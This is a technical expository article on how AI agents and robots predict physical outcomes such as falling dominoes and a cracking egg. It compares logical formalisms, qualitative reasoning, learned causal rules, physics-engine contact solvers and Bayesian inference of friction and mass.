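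The missing formulas are called frame axioms. One would state that moving an object doesn't change its colour. With M actions and N properties, there are almost M × N frame axioms, so a robot with 20 actions in a world of 100 properties needs nearly 2,000 formulas to state what its actions don't change. The frame problem is how to reach the same conclusions without writing all these axioms.

The usual solution is a default, the "common sense law of inertia", under which a property stays as it is unless there is evidence that something changed it. Classical logic cannot express this default, because exceptions must be able to cancel it and in classical logic a new premise never removes an old conclusion. Logicians therefore built non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel a conclusion. Some early versions allowed odd outcomes. In the Yale shooting problem, someone loads a gun,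 waits, and fires it at a turkey, and the logic allowed the gun to unload itself during the wait. Later systems avoid this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved".

The logic still has to describe changes that continue after an action ends, such as a domino's fall. If the domino's tilt stayed the same until another action changed it, a domino partway through its fall would hang in the air at 30 degrees.

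The default that most things stay the same also depends on the choice of properties. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued this by calling any particle a "fridgeon" while his fridge is switched on, so that switching it off changes a property of every particle in the universe. Similarly, if a program describes each domino by its distance from the top of domino A, pushing A changes a property of every domino in the row. Somebody therefore has to find a description under which most things stay the same.

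### The ramification problem

The direct effect of the push is that A tilts. The fall of the other nineteen dominoes, the broken glass and the wet carpet are indirect effects, or ramifications. The description of the action "push" cannot include them all, because they depend on what is standing nearby. The encyclopedia describes a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard and updates the cup's position in its database, but if there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too.

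A workable way to predict an action's indirect effects, or ramifications, is to write causal rules separately from the actions and apply them repeatedly until nothing new follows. One such rule is that a falling domino knocks over the next. Thielscher's *The Qualification Problem* builds on a logic that handles ramifications this way, so the problem has a solution in theory. In practice, errors propagate too. If the domino rule is right 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all nineteen links in a row of twenty dominoes right only about 38 per cent of the time.

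### The qualification problem

John McCarthy named the qualification problem in 1977. The problem is that a rule about what an action will cause has endless exceptions. In the standard example, a car won't start if there is a potato in the tailpipe. A driver who had to rule out the potato and everything else that could go wrong would never set off. Thielscher points out that even after the driver checks the tailpipe, somebody could block it while the driver walks round to the door.

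McCarthy dealt with this by grouping all such obstacles under one word, "abnormal", and having the logic assume as few abnormalities as possible. For dominoes, the rule becomes "B will tilt unless something about it is abnormal", and being glued down counts as abnormal. A program can then predict that B will tilt without checking for glue, and withdraw the prediction if it finds some.

This simple version has a serious flaw, which Thielscher demonstrates with a robot that glues a block to a table and then tries to lift it. The sensible conclusion is that the gluing works and the lifting fails, which takes one abnormality, a block that won't move. But the logic also allows the glue to be faulty and the lifting to succeed, which takes one abnormality too. Because the counts are equal, the program can't predict whether either action will succeed. Thielscher's solution is to count only abnormalities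 without a cause. The stuck block then doesn't count, because the gluing caused it, but the faulty glue does.

Thielscher's method determines which conclusions follow from a given set of rules and causes, but someone still has to write the rules, including the one that connects glue with immovability. The method also doesn't help much in predicting whether a domino 1.7 times as heavy as its neighbour will fall, because nothing about that domino is abnormal and the outcome has to be calculated.

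All three problems therefore have logical solutions that specialists accept or can at least use, and most of the remaining work is describing the physical world. The survey *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning* similarly reports that time is the only domain in which representation is close to solved, and that much about physics remains unknown despite considerable work.

### Hayes's naive physics

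Patrick Hayes proposed the most ambitious plan for doing that work. In his *Naive Physics Manifesto* and its 1985 sequel, he urged AI researchers to write down in logic what ordinary people know about the physical world. This "naive physics" would cover topics such as liquids, containers, support and falling, without the equations of a physics course. *A Generic Framework for Approximate Simulation in Commonsense Reasoning Systems* (Johnston and Williams, 2007) reports that Hayes wanted the field to give up its "toy worlds" because commonsense knowledge is orders of magnitude larger than any of them and would need new methods to manage.

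Reasoning with rules is appealing partly because everyday knowledge gives firm answers from very little information. Davis, Marcus and Frazier-Logue note that a person can tell that groceries will stay in a bag while knowing only roughly what shape they are or what the bag is made of. Davis and Marcus use such cases in a broader argument against simulation. A rule about containers can cover all bags at once, whereas a simulation needs a particular bag and a particular set of groceries.

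Systems that reason with rules find physical outcomes hard to predict because the rules are hard to write. Johnston and Williams complain that logic gives little guidance on which of two descriptions is better, that inconsistencies are hard to find, and that different people make different simplifications, so the resulting theories don't fit together.

### Reasoning with signs and orderings

Qualitative reasoning tries to describe physical quantities without using numbers. In 1984, Johan de Kleer and John Seely Brown replaced ordinary equations with equations about signs, in which a quantity is positive, zero or negative and is rising, steady or falling. In the same year, Kenneth Forbus published a theory built around processes such as flowing, heating and moving. Each process starts when certain conditions hold, and it raises some quantities and lowers others. Forbus also used orderings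 between quantities, such as a kettle's temperature being below the boiling point of water.

Signs add up easily when they agree. Two forward pushes give a forward push. A forward push and a backward push give no definite answer:

(+) + (+) = (+)

(+) + (−) = unknown

Suppose domino A has just struck domino B and is leaning on its back. A pushes B forwards, but B's own weight pulls it back until it reaches its balance angle. A system that reasons only from the directions of these two effects, without their sizes, cannot predict whether B will speed up, turn steadily or slow down. If B slows down, the system also cannot predict whether it will reach the balance angle before it stops.

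If the program knows that the forward push is stronger than the backward pull all the way to the balance angle, it can predict that B falls. But someone has to supply that fact, which for an unfamiliar row requires measuring the dominoes and calculating. The strengths also change as B tilts, so a comparison that holds at the start may fail a few degrees later. Widening the gap also has opposing effects, because A hits B faster but lower down.

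De Kleer had run into the same limit in the 1970s with NEWTON, a program that solved problems about objects sliding along curved tracks. The program could determine by qualitative reasoning that an object approaching a hill might go over or slide back, but it used equations to find out which. Whether the domino gets over its energy hill is the same kind of question.

A list of possible outcomes can still be useful. If the first domino in a row of twenty falls, the wave can stop after any of the first nineteen or run to the end, so there are twenty possible endings, including one in which the last domino strikes the glass. That possibility may be reason enough for a cautious robot to move the glass out of the way. A single simulation gives only one ending, which may be wrong if its friction value is wrong. Benjamin Kuipers, who wrote a well-known qualitative simulator called QSIM, proved that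 its list includes every behaviour the real system could show, provided the qualitative description is correct. The list may also include behaviours that could never happen.

Qualitative models are also good at explaining outcomes. A model that can produce the explanation "B stayed up because it is heavier than A" also implies that a lighter B would be easier to topple, whatever the exact weights. A table of positions and speeds at sixty steps per second contains more information but doesn't identify the cause.

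### Cracking an egg

Commonsense Reasoning's *Problem Page* includes a test for logical theories of the physical world that Ernest Davis proposed in 1997. A cook cracks a raw egg against the edge of a glass bowl, pulls the two halves of the shell apart and lets the contents fall into the bowl with the yolk unbroken. The task is to describe this formally and then work out what happens in variants. The cook may strike very fast or very slowly. The bowl may be upside down, or made of paper or soft clay. The egg may be hard-boiled, or replaced with a coconut or an M&M.

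Rules that give the right ending for one story are easy to write, so the real test is whether they also work for variants of that story. Davis (1998) suggested in *The Naive Physics Perplex* that the depth of people's understanding shows most readily in their ability to explore variants. McCarthy called the corresponding virtue in a formal theory elaboration tolerance, meaning that a small change to the story should require only a small change to the theory.

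Three logicians, Vladimir Lifschitz, Leora Morgenstern and Murray Shanahan, published solutions. Shanahan's *An Attempt to Formalise a Non-Trivial Benchmark Problem in Common Sense Reasoning* uses the event calculus, a logic for reasoning about events and what they change. Morgenstern's solution is the most developed and has 92 axioms and definitions.

Johnston and Williams instead used a program called Slick, which models an eggshell as 60 particles connected by 90 springy links called "joins". At each instant, Slick copies every particle's position from the instant before, adjusts the copy for momentum, gravity and the pull of the joins, and then enforces hard limits such as the floor. A join that stretches too far snaps. Slick has no rule about cracking, but when the egg hits the table, some joins snap, others then carry more load and snap in turn, and a crack runs along the shell. Copying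 positions also avoids the frame problem, because anything that no force disturbs stays where it was.

The doctoral thesis *Practical Artificial Commonsense* (Johnston, 2009) works through the variants with a successor system, Comirit, and compares it with Morgenstern's axioms. The table shows part of the comparison.

| Variant | Morgenstern's axioms | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Very fast or very slow blow | No notion of force | Change the force |
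| Bowl smaller than the egg | Change the bowl's size | Change the bowl's size |
| Bowl upside down | Change its orientation, though the theory misses that cracking the egg is now harder | Turn the bowl over |
| Bowl of soft clay | Add axioms about hardness | Change its rigidity and brittleness |
| Bowl of loose-leaf paper | Add axioms about hardness | Change its rigidity and add a rule for wet paper |
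| Hard-boiled egg | No notion of how the contents stick to the shell | Change the rigidity and brittleness of the contents |
| Coconut | No notion of the large forces needed | Replace the egg with a coconut |

By Johnston's count, Morgenstern's theory cannot handle seven of the eleven standard variants, while the simulation handles all of them with little more than new settings. The simulation uses seven physical laws, including gravity, the stiffness of solids and the surface tension of liquids.

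The comparison of seven laws with 92 axioms makes the simulation look simpler than it is. The laws also require a three-dimensional model of the egg and values for its shell's stiffness and breaking point. Johnston set some of these values by trial and error until the simulated egg behaved like a real one. The thesis includes pictures of the basic case and two variants, but for most of the other variants Johnston only argues that the right settings would work. The simulation also omits the cook's hands and intentions, as do the logical solutions.

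Setting values by eye can also hide mistakes. In Slick's published rules, gravity moves each particle down by ½g(Δt)² at every step, where Δt is the length of the step, and momentum carries each movement over into the next step, so particles accelerate at only half of g. This error can go unnoticed because an egg that falls too slowly can still crack convincingly if its shell is set to be weak enough.

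Even so, the variants are strong evidence for predicting outcomes by simulation. The reason, according to Kunze, Dolha and colleagues in *Simulation-based Temporal Projection of Everyday Robot Object Manipulation*, is that axioms often leave out quantities on the assumption that they don't matter, but the result of hitting an egg depends on exactly where and how hard the robot hits it.

### What the hybrid keeps from logic

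A simulation runs only forwards in time. In *Autonomous Learning of Commonsense Simulations*, Johnston and Williams give the example of spilled milk. A program cannot run the puddle backwards to find out how it got there. It needs something else to suggest a possible cause, such as someone dropping an open carton, and can then simulate that to see whether a similar puddle results. Simulations are also poorly suited to storing facts such as the name of the Queen of England.

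Comirit therefore embeds its simulations in a logical search. It uses analytic tableaux, a method that breaks a statement down into a tree. The tree splits into branches at each "or" in the statement, and a branch closes if it contains a contradiction. The branches that stay open describe the ways the world could be.

In one of Johnston and Williams's examples, a household robot has to push a one-kilogram object for one second with a force of either one or two newtons. Any speed of 1.5 metres per second or more is unsafe. The tree splits into a branch for each force. Logic alone cannot rule out either branch, so Comirit runs a simulation in each. The harder push gives two metres per second, which contradicts the safety limit, so Comirit closes that branch. The softer push gives one metre per second, so the robot can use it.

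In a more complex example from Johnston's thesis, a robot faces a sandwich, a cookie and a mug of coffee. Logical rules about table manners rule out starting with the cookie or the coffee. Simulation rules out lifting the sandwich by its top slice, because the sandwich falls apart. The robot can still lift the sandwich from below, quickly or slowly. Table manners would be hard to simulate, and a full theory of how sandwiches behave would be tedious to write in logic.

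The same tree can hold alternative estimates of an object's hidden properties. Johnston and Williams gave Comirit observations of virtual boxes and balls under known pushes, and it kept the estimate of mass and elasticity that best reproduced them. Its predicted images had a pixel accuracy of 94 per cent after one pair of observations and 97.5 per cent after four pairs. The images were simple two-dimensional views, so much of each one may have been easy to predict.

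Kunze and colleagues combined simulation and logic in a different order. They simulated a robot cracking an egg, recorded what happened, and translated the record into logical statements such as "the shell is broken at this time". A program could then answer questions from those statements. They argue that a robot choosing an action is helped more by knowing whether the coffee will spill than by a full description of how it will flow, and that having so few outcomes to compare shortens the search.

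### Learned rules with delays

The case for symbols is stronger in later work, where the agent learns its own rules. Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) observe in *ExoPredicator* that people can plan a flight abroad without considering the colour of the aeroplane. Their system learns rules that leave out such detail. It separates the robot's actions from the processes that then unfold on their own, such as a kettle coming to the boil or a row of dominoes falling.

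Each rule, or "causal process", has conditions that start it, conditions that must continue to hold, an effect, and a probability distribution over the delay before the effect occurs. In one learned rule, a jug in a running coffee machine fills after about 17 time steps, give or take six or seven. When the starting conditions become true, the planner samples a delay from the distribution and schedules the effect. If the robot removes the jug too early, the conditions no longer hold and the planner cancels the effect.

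For learning, the rules also have strengths. When an effect falls due, the probability that a false statement becomes true is

p = 1/(1 + exp(W_F − W))

Here W is the strength of the rule and W_F is a weight favouring no change. If W exceeds W_F by 3, the change happens with a probability of about 95 per cent. W_F is a single learned number that replaces thousands of frame axioms.

To find the rules, the system groups the changes that the robot's own actions don't explain and collects the statements that were true before each change. There can be as many as 2⁵⁰ combinations of these statements, so a language model proposes a few plausible sets of conditions. The system then picks the set that best fits the data, using a statistical score that penalizes complexity. A language model also suggests new predicates and writes short programs to test for them.

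In the domino tasks, a simulated robot has to place blue dominoes so that pushing a green one topples every purple one. Some tasks include a red target, which is too heavy to fall, and the correct response is then to declare the task impossible. The robot trains on a grid of three squares by two with one movable domino, and the test uses a larger grid and two movable dominoes. The main rule it learned is almost the one at the start of this section:

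Tilting(A) ∧ Upright(B) ∧ InFront(A, B) ∧ neither is immovable → Tilting(B) after about 2 steps

The system invented the predicate for "immovable" itself. Another of its rules has a tilting domino end up toppled after about five steps.

The learned rules solved 98.7 per cent of the domino tasks, about the same as the 97.3 per cent for handwritten rules. In the other four test worlds, which involved coffee, plants, boiling water and a ball blown by fans, the learned rules solved between 92 and 99 per cent. A version that learned nothing solved none of the tasks in those four worlds, but it scored 62 per cent on the dominoes because it classified most of the tasks as impossible, which is correct whenever there is a red target. The learned rules' domino score should therefore be compared with that 62 per cent.

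Liang and colleagues also report better results than three other kinds of system:

- MAPLE learns by trial and error which skill to use. It did poorly even with a thousand times as much practice.
- ViLa asks a vision-language model for a plan. It coped when the test closely resembled the demonstration, and got much worse when it had to discover a new rule or combine skills in a new way. The model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models might do better.
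- VisualPredicator learns rules only for the robot's own actions, so it had to treat a falling domino as an effect of the robot's waiting. Its rules for waiting could not mention the neighbouring domino that did the pushing.

When the researchers gave every process in their hand-written rules the same delay, the planner classified most domino tasks as unsolvable.

The system succeeds partly because its world is simple. The dominoes stand on a grid, so the planner never has to judge how differences in spacing affect the outcome. The red dominoes are far too heavy to fall, so there are no borderline cases of "immovable". The prompt for inventing predicates forbids distances and angles, and suggests that colour might reveal a property such as being too heavy. If the learned test does rely on colour, it would classify a red domino made of light wood as immovable. The method also allows only one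 cause for each effect. In the boiling-water tasks, the system learned that water spills when there is no jug under the tap, but not that it spills when the jug is full.

The rules could still help a robot facing a real row of dominoes. The robot could use them to quickly find an arrangement worth trying, and they remain valid when the row gets longer. But it cannot use them to predict whether a domino 1.7 times as heavy as its neighbour will fall. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, a physics engine called PyBullet computed every collision, and the learned rules summarise the results.

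## How does a physics engine compute what happens next?

A physics engine is a program that computes, in small time steps, how bodies move and collide. It is one way to build the transition function F. When no bodies are touching, computing the next state takes little more than a few multiplications. Contact causes most of the difficulty and most of the differences between engines.

Real contact forces come from atoms that repel each other and from microscopic bumps that catch and deform. According to *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026), simulating these directly is impractical at the scale of a robot. Engines therefore reproduce only the two main effects of contact: surfaces don't pass through each other, and friction takes energy away from sliding objects.

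### One time step

The engine first adds up the forces on each body other than contact forces, such as gravity or the pull of a motor. It then updates the velocity as if nothing were in the way:

free velocity = velocity + Δt × force / mass

Δt is the length of the step. Torque and rotational inertia update the body's spin in the same way.

Next, the engine looks for bodies that touch or overlap. Twenty dominoes, a table and a glass make 22 bodies and 231 pairs, so engines quickly discard pairs that are far apart and examine only the rest closely. For each contact, the engine records the point, the direction perpendicular to the surfaces (the normal) and the gap, which is negative if the bodies overlap. This step can also introduce errors. Beker and colleagues cite a comparison of eight methods for finding contact points, none of which was right in every test.

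The engine then computes the contact impulses. An impulse is a force multiplied by the time for which it acts, and it equals the change in momentum that it causes. If two bodies close at speed u, the impulse along the normal is

N = (1 + e) × M × u

Here e is the restitution and M is the effective mass at the contact. For a head-on collision, 1/M = 1/m₁ + 1/m₂. M is smaller if the collision also makes the bodies rotate. A contact can push but not pull, so the engine replaces any negative N with zero. For friction, it computes the impulse T that would stop the sliding and caps it at μN.

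Finally, the engine moves each body at its corrected velocity:

new position = position + Δt × new velocity

In pseudocode, a whole step looks like this:

```
for each body:
    velocity += dt * force / mass
    spin     += dt * torque / inertia

contacts = find touching or overlapping pairs
for each contact:
    target = e * closing_speed
    N = 0
    T = 0

repeat several times:
    for each contact:
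        N_new = max(0, N + M * (target - separating_speed))
        apply impulse (N_new - N) along the normal
        N = N_new

        T_new = clamp(T - M_t * sliding_speed, -mu * N, mu * N)
        apply impulse (T_new - T) along the surface
        T = T_new

for each body:
    position += dt * velocity
    angle    += dt * spin
```

M_t is the effective mass for sliding. The inner loop uses sequential impulses, the method on which Erin Catto built the two-dimensional engine Box2D. In a post for Box2D (2024), Catto explains that the limits apply to the running totals N and T, not to each correction, so that a later pass can reduce an impulse that an earlier pass made too large. This prevents jitter. Games typically use four to eight passes. Many engines also start from the previous step's impulses instead of zero, so the solution for a domino at rest improves from step to step.

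The pseudocode doesn't correct overlaps between bodies. A simple way to do so is to add enough separating speed to remove part of the overlap, such as a fifth, in each step. Catto says this takes little computation but is crude, because the extra speed can add energy to the scene. Some newer solvers move the bodies apart, then remove the extra speed by running the contact loop again without the correction.

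Gravity gives a resting domino a small downward speed at every step, which would keep it hopping if e were above zero. To prevent this, Box2D treats slow collisions as having no bounce. In the example row, the first domino hits the second at only 23 centimetres per second. If the engine's cut-off speed is higher than that, the user's value of e has no effect on this collision.

Box2D's manual recommends steps of 1/60 of a second, each divided into four sub-steps. In the example's steady wave, each domino is at the front for about 23 milliseconds, which is barely more than one full step but five or six sub-steps.

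### A block sliding to a stop

A sliding block shows how the length of the step affects the result. The block starts at 1 metre per second on a level floor with μ = 0.2. Friction slows it by μg = 1.962 metres per second every second, so the exact stopping distance is

v²/(2μg) = 1/(2 × 0.2 × 9.81) ≈ 0.255 metres

The table compares this with what an engine would compute.

| Length of step | Velocity updated first | Position updated first |
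|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.206 m | 0.306 m |
| 1/60 s | 0.247 m | 0.263 m |
| 0.01 s | 0.250 m | 0.260 m |
| 1/240 s | 0.253 m | 0.257 m |

If the engine updates velocity first, it moves the block through each step at its speed at the end of that step. The block is slowing down, so this speed is too low and the block stops short. If the engine updates position first, it uses the speed at the start of the step, and the block goes too far. In both cases the error is about half the initial speed multiplied by Δt, so making the steps a tenth as long cuts the error to about a tenth.

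The limit on friction matters in the last step. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the block is moving at 0.019 metres per second after five steps, and full friction would reduce its velocity by another 0.196 metres per second. An engine that always applied the full force μN would therefore send the block backwards. The pseudocode applies only the impulse needed to stop it.

The two orders are equally inaccurate for the block, but not for every system. For a weight that bobs on a spring once a second, updating position first with steps of 0.01 seconds increases the energy by about 48 per cent every second. Updating velocity first keeps the energy close to its starting value. The *Computation* chapter of the documentation for MuJoCo, an engine widely used in robotics, calls updating velocity first "strictly better", and MuJoCo doesn't offer the other order. The game engine described in CryEngine's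 *In Depth Simulation Description* updates positions first.

### Why contact is the hard part

Between collisions, a domino's velocity changes smoothly, and a short step captures the change well. In a collision between rigid bodies, the velocity jumps. An engine with fixed steps usually registers the collision slightly early or late, and it can miss the collision altogether. A ball moving at 10 metres per second travels 17 centimetres in 1/60 of a second, so it could be in front of a 7.5 mm domino at one step and behind it at the next. By default, Box2D checks for such misses only against things that can't move, such as walls. To stop the ball from passing through a domino, the user has to mark the ball as a "bullet". Other programs compute the exact moment of each collision, but Beker and colleagues report that this usually takes far more computation.

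Contacts also affect one another, so the engine has to solve them together. Suppose three equal blocks lie in a line on a frictionless surface and don't bounce when they collide. Block A arrives at 1 metre per second and hits B, which is touching C. All three should end up moving at 0.333 metres per second. A solver that handles one contact at a time first brings A and B to 0.5. It then brings B and C to 0.25, but A is still moving at 0.5 and runs into B again. Each further pass cuts the difference between A's speed and that of B and C to a quarter of what it was, and after four passes the speeds are 0.336, 0.332 and 0.332.

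If A and C each weigh 100 times as much as B, the shared speed should be about 0.50. After four passes, A is still moving at 0.96 and C at only 0.04. Their speeds take about 230 passes to come within one centimetre per second of each other, because B is so light that each pass transfers little momentum through it.

Because of this problem, Box2D's manual advises giving all objects similar densities. MuJoCo offers the one-contact-at-a-time method, but its documentation warns that the method is slow when masses differ greatly. The method can also make a symmetrical pile move asymmetrically, because it handles the contacts in some order. MuJoCo's default is Newton's method, which adjusts all the contacts at once and usually finishes in about five rounds. If an agent's engine uses a few passes of sequential impulses, its predictions about a light domino between two heavy ones may be unreliable.

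Friction adds a choice between sticking and sliding. For a contact without bounce, the conditions are

gap + Δt × w ≥ 0,  N ≥ 0,  (gap + Δt × w) × N = 0

|T| ≤ μN, and if the surfaces slide, |T| = μN against the motion

Here w is the speed at which the surfaces separate after the step. According to the first line, the bodies can't overlap and the contact can't pull, and it pushes only if the gap has closed. The speeds also depend on the impulses:

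speeds at the contacts = free speeds + G × impulses

G is a table of numbers that shows how much an impulse at each contact changes the speed at every other contact. The solver has to work out whether each contact will separate, stick or slide. Six fallen dominoes that each touch the table and a neighbour have 12 contacts, and with three options for each, there are 3¹², or more than half a million, combinations. In the worst case the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every such scene.

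In three dimensions, friction can point in any direction along the surface, so the allowed forces form a cone. *Modeling the Frictional Contact of Continuum Robots with Environments through Linear Complementarity* describes how Anitescu and Potra simplified this cone in 1997.

As the same 2026 paper explains, they replaced the round cone with a many-sided pyramid, which turns the curved condition into a set of linear ones. With a four-sided pyramid that fits inside the cone, friction can be up to 29 per cent too low along the diagonals, so a block pushed diagonally may slide up to 41 per cent too far.

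Even an exact solver may face a problem with more than one correct answer. A four-legged table on a rigid floor can distribute its weight among its legs in infinitely many ways. Friction can also allow more than one motion, and the result then depends on which solution the solver reaches.

### Hard and soft contact

The conditions above describe hard contact, in which bodies never overlap. MuJoCo uses soft contact, which lets bodies sink into each other slightly and pushes them apart with something like a damped spring. For a simple contact, the acceleration is roughly

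d × (−b × speed − k × overlap) + (1 − d) × (acceleration without the contact)

Here k is the spring's stiffness, b is its damping, and d is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the contact. MuJoCo then finds all the contact forces together by minimizing a convex (bowl-shaped) function. This function has only one lowest point, so the problem always has one solution, which standard methods find quickly.

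Because the contact is soft, a ball at rest sinks into the floor by g(1 − d)τ², where τ is a time constant that sets how fast the spring responds. With d = 0.9 and τ = 0.02 seconds, it sinks about 0.4 mm, whatever its weight. That would be invisible in most scenes, but the example domino only has to rise 0.29 mm to tip, so an agent needs stiffer settings to predict the tipping threshold accurately.

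In MuJoCo, an object that should stick slips slowly, which the documentation describes as part of the design. Users can reduce the slip with a setting that stiffens friction, or remove it with an extra pass over the friction forces, though that pass sometimes makes complicated scenes unstable. MuJoCo has no setting for restitution (how much an object bounces), so users lower the damping to produce a bounce. The usual damping setting produces almost none.

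MuJoCo's developers argue that soft contact is more than an easier-to-compute substitute for hard contact. Every real material gives a little, they say, and the parts of a robot that touch things are often soft by design, so both models are approximations. This argument is stronger for a rubber fingertip than for a plastic domino. Beker and colleagues show that convex models can make sliding objects lift off the surface and resting objects creep. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) found in *Contact Models in Robotics* that some common approximations can severely widen the gap between simulation and reality.

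Newer engines have nevertheless built on MuJoCo. Genesis World's engine, described in *Rigid constraint model*, uses the same soft formulation and accepts small constraint violations in return for stability with long time steps. According to *MuJoCo Integration*, Newton can use MuJoCo as its solver and adds its own collision detection, which handles hollow and irregular shapes that MuJoCo's does not.

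### How errors travel along a chain

An engine's errors compound along a chain, just as the domino rule's do. If it predicts each of ten independent links correctly 95 per cent of the time, it gets the whole chain right about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). To get the whole chain right 95 per cent of the time, it would need to predict each link correctly 99.5 per cent of the time.

Links are rarely independent, because they share causes of error. If the friction value is wrong for one domino, it is probably wrong for all of them. With 95 per cent accuracy per link, the chance that all ten links are right could be anywhere from 50 per cent, if no two links ever fail in the same run, to 95 per cent, if they always fail together. Shared errors raise that chance above the 60 per cent expected for independent links, but rerunning the simulation with the same wrong friction value won't reveal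 them.

Each link also starts from the state the previous one produced, and it can shrink or magnify an error in that state. In a uniform row of dominoes, an error in the wave's energy shrinks to 64 per cent of its size at each collision, so an error in the first push soon disappears. But with billiard balls, if each ball is ten diameters from the next, a small error in direction grows about ninefold at each collision. An aiming error of a thousandth of a degree becomes 6.6 degrees after four collisions, so the fourth ball struck misses the next one.

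Errors can also grow from step to step. In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to predict simple scenes simulated in MuJoCo. One network, MoSim, had low error over short rollouts, but its error grew exponentially over long ones. The researchers attribute this to MoSim predicting each state only from the previous one, with little ability to correct itself.

Mixed chains are harder to predict than uniform rows because their links have different thresholds, and some margins may be narrow. In the example row, each falling domino releases 47 times the energy needed to tip the next, so an engine can be quite inaccurate and still correctly predict that the row falls. If the last domino releases a ball onto a seesaw, the result may depend on a difference of a few per cent between the ball and the counterweight.

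Suppose the error in the predicted energy follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the threshold. If a link has 20 per cent more energy than it needs, the prediction for it is wrong about once in 30,000 times. With only 5 per cent to spare, it is wrong 16 per cent of the time. One link with that small a margin limits the chance of predicting the whole chain correctly to 84 per cent, however reliable the other nine predictions are. An agent would gain more by measuring that link more carefully than by improving its model of the rest.

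### Engines against real impacts

*Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) tested three engines against 550 recorded tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. Bullet treated contact as hard and solved one contact at a time. The tested version of Drake modelled contact as stiff springs with damping, and MuJoCo used its convex soft-contact model. The researchers gave each engine the cube's measured size, mass and starting motion, and adjusted the engine's friction, stiffness and damping to fit the tosses as well as possible.

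| Engine | Average position error | Average rotation error | Best-fitting friction coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 1.35 cm | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 1.49 cm | 16.5° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 2.51 cm | 21.7° | 0.22 |

The time steps were 1/1480 of a second long, and shorter steps didn't help, so the errors came mainly from the contact models. MuJoCo spread each impact over a longer time with lower peak forces, and no setting fixed this for all the tosses. Soft contacts alone can't explain MuJoCo's errors, since Drake also used soft contacts and did as well as Bullet.

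The rotation errors varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 degrees or more. The simulation predicted most tosses well, but in a few, the simulated cube slid where the real one bounced and landed on a different face. An average error of 16.5 degrees therefore combines many good predictions with some wrong outcomes, as one would expect near a threshold.

A friction coefficient copied from a table may not suit a particular engine. The researchers tilted the surface until the cube slid and measured a coefficient of 0.18. The best value for Drake was about half the measured one, and the best value for Bullet was twice the measured one. The sliding block in the earlier example would stop after 0.51 metres with Drake's value and 0.14 metres with Bullet's. The fitted value partly makes up for other faults in the engine, so a value that works in one engine may fail in another.

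The engines also reproduced bouncing poorly, even though this cube barely bounced (e = 0.125). Plastic dominoes bounce much more. On some tosses, all three engines failed, often when an edge or corner hit the table with friction. Falling dominoes hit each other with their edges, so the cube results give little reason to trust the engines when it is close whether one domino will knock over the next.

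The same researchers simulated 22 landings by Cassie, a two-legged robot, in Drake and MuJoCo. Over the 50 milliseconds around each impact, both engines closely matched the vertical motion of the robot's pelvis. MuJoCo's overall error was somewhat lower than Drake's. Cassie has rubber pads on its feet, so this fits the argument that soft contact models suit soft parts. But the MuJoCo version of the robot also included leg rods that the Drake version only approximated, which could also explain the difference. When Cassie landed on the backs of its feet, both engines exaggerated the twisting because they modelled each contact as a point, which can't resist twisting the way a patch of rubber does.

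Acosta and colleagues conclude that engines capture most of the motion and are suitable for designing and checking robot controllers. This is fair for a controller that can correct itself after landing, but a robot that pushes a domino can't correct anything once the row starts to fall. The engines have changed since 2021. Beker and colleagues place Drake's newer solver in the same mathematical family as MuJoCo's, so the ranking in the table may no longer hold.

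### Gradients and recent work on contact

Some engines, called differentiable engines, also compute gradients, which describe how a small change in an input would change the result. For instance, a gradient might give how much farther the glass slides for each extra centimetre per second of push speed. An agent can use this to improve a push directly instead of trying many pushes at random.

Contact makes gradients unreliable. If a simulated ball stops a centimetre short of a domino, a slightly faster ball still doesn't touch it, so the gradient is zero and the agent can't tell from it that pushing harder would help. MuJoCo lets users make contacts act at a distance early in the search and then reduce the effect, so that the final plan is physically realistic.

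In September 2026, MuJoCo added an experimental method that solves the contacts and the time step as a single problem. Its older methods first compute an acceleration and then use it to advance the scene, so a gradient of the acceleration isn't quite the gradient of the step. The new method removes this mismatch. It also stays stable when contacts are very stiff, whatever the length of the step, but it adds some damping.

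Beker and colleagues describe how to get hard contact from a soft solver by running it repeatedly in an outer loop, correcting for the softness each time, until the result satisfies the exact conditions. They also point out an easy mistake to make when computing gradients. As a curved object rolls, the contact point moves across its surface, but the formula that engines use for contact speeds treats the point as fixed to the object. That is correct for simulating a step, but a planner that predicts how the contact point will move has to include the curvature.

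Even an exact gradient can't predict what happens across a threshold. If a push leaves the domino one per cent short of tipping, the gradient shows how much further it would rock with a slightly harder push, but not that the harder push would topple the whole row.

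## How does an agent learn masses and friction it cannot see, and plan with them?

An agent can estimate hidden properties such as mass and friction by running a physics engine with many candidate values and keeping the ones that reproduce the motion it observed. This is called parameter inference. Several values usually fit almost equally well, so a careful agent plans with all the remaining values, not just the best one.

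### Matching simulations to what happened

Suppose a robot sets a block sliding at 1 metre per second and sees it stop after 25 centimetres, with a measurement error of about 1 centimetre. The robot doesn't know the friction coefficient, so it treats the values from 0.15 to 0.25, in steps of 0.01, as equally likely. It simulates the slide for each value and compares the simulated stopping distance with the measured one.

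| Candidate friction coefficient | Simulated stopping distance | Probability after the slide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 28.3 cm | 0.2% |
| 0.19 | 26.8 cm | 9% |
| 0.20 | 25.5 cm | 43% |
| 0.21 | 24.3 cm | 37% |
| 0.22 | 23.2 cm | 9% |
| 0.23 | 22.2 cm | 1% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule:

P(θ | motion) = P(motion | θ) × P(θ) / P(motion)

P(θ) is the prior, the probability the agent gave θ before the slide. P(motion | θ) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed motion if θ were the true value. In the example, the likelihood follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, so a coefficient of 0.18 has a low likelihood because its prediction is off by 3.3 centimetres. P(motion) is the same for every candidate and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result, P(θ | motion), is the posterior.

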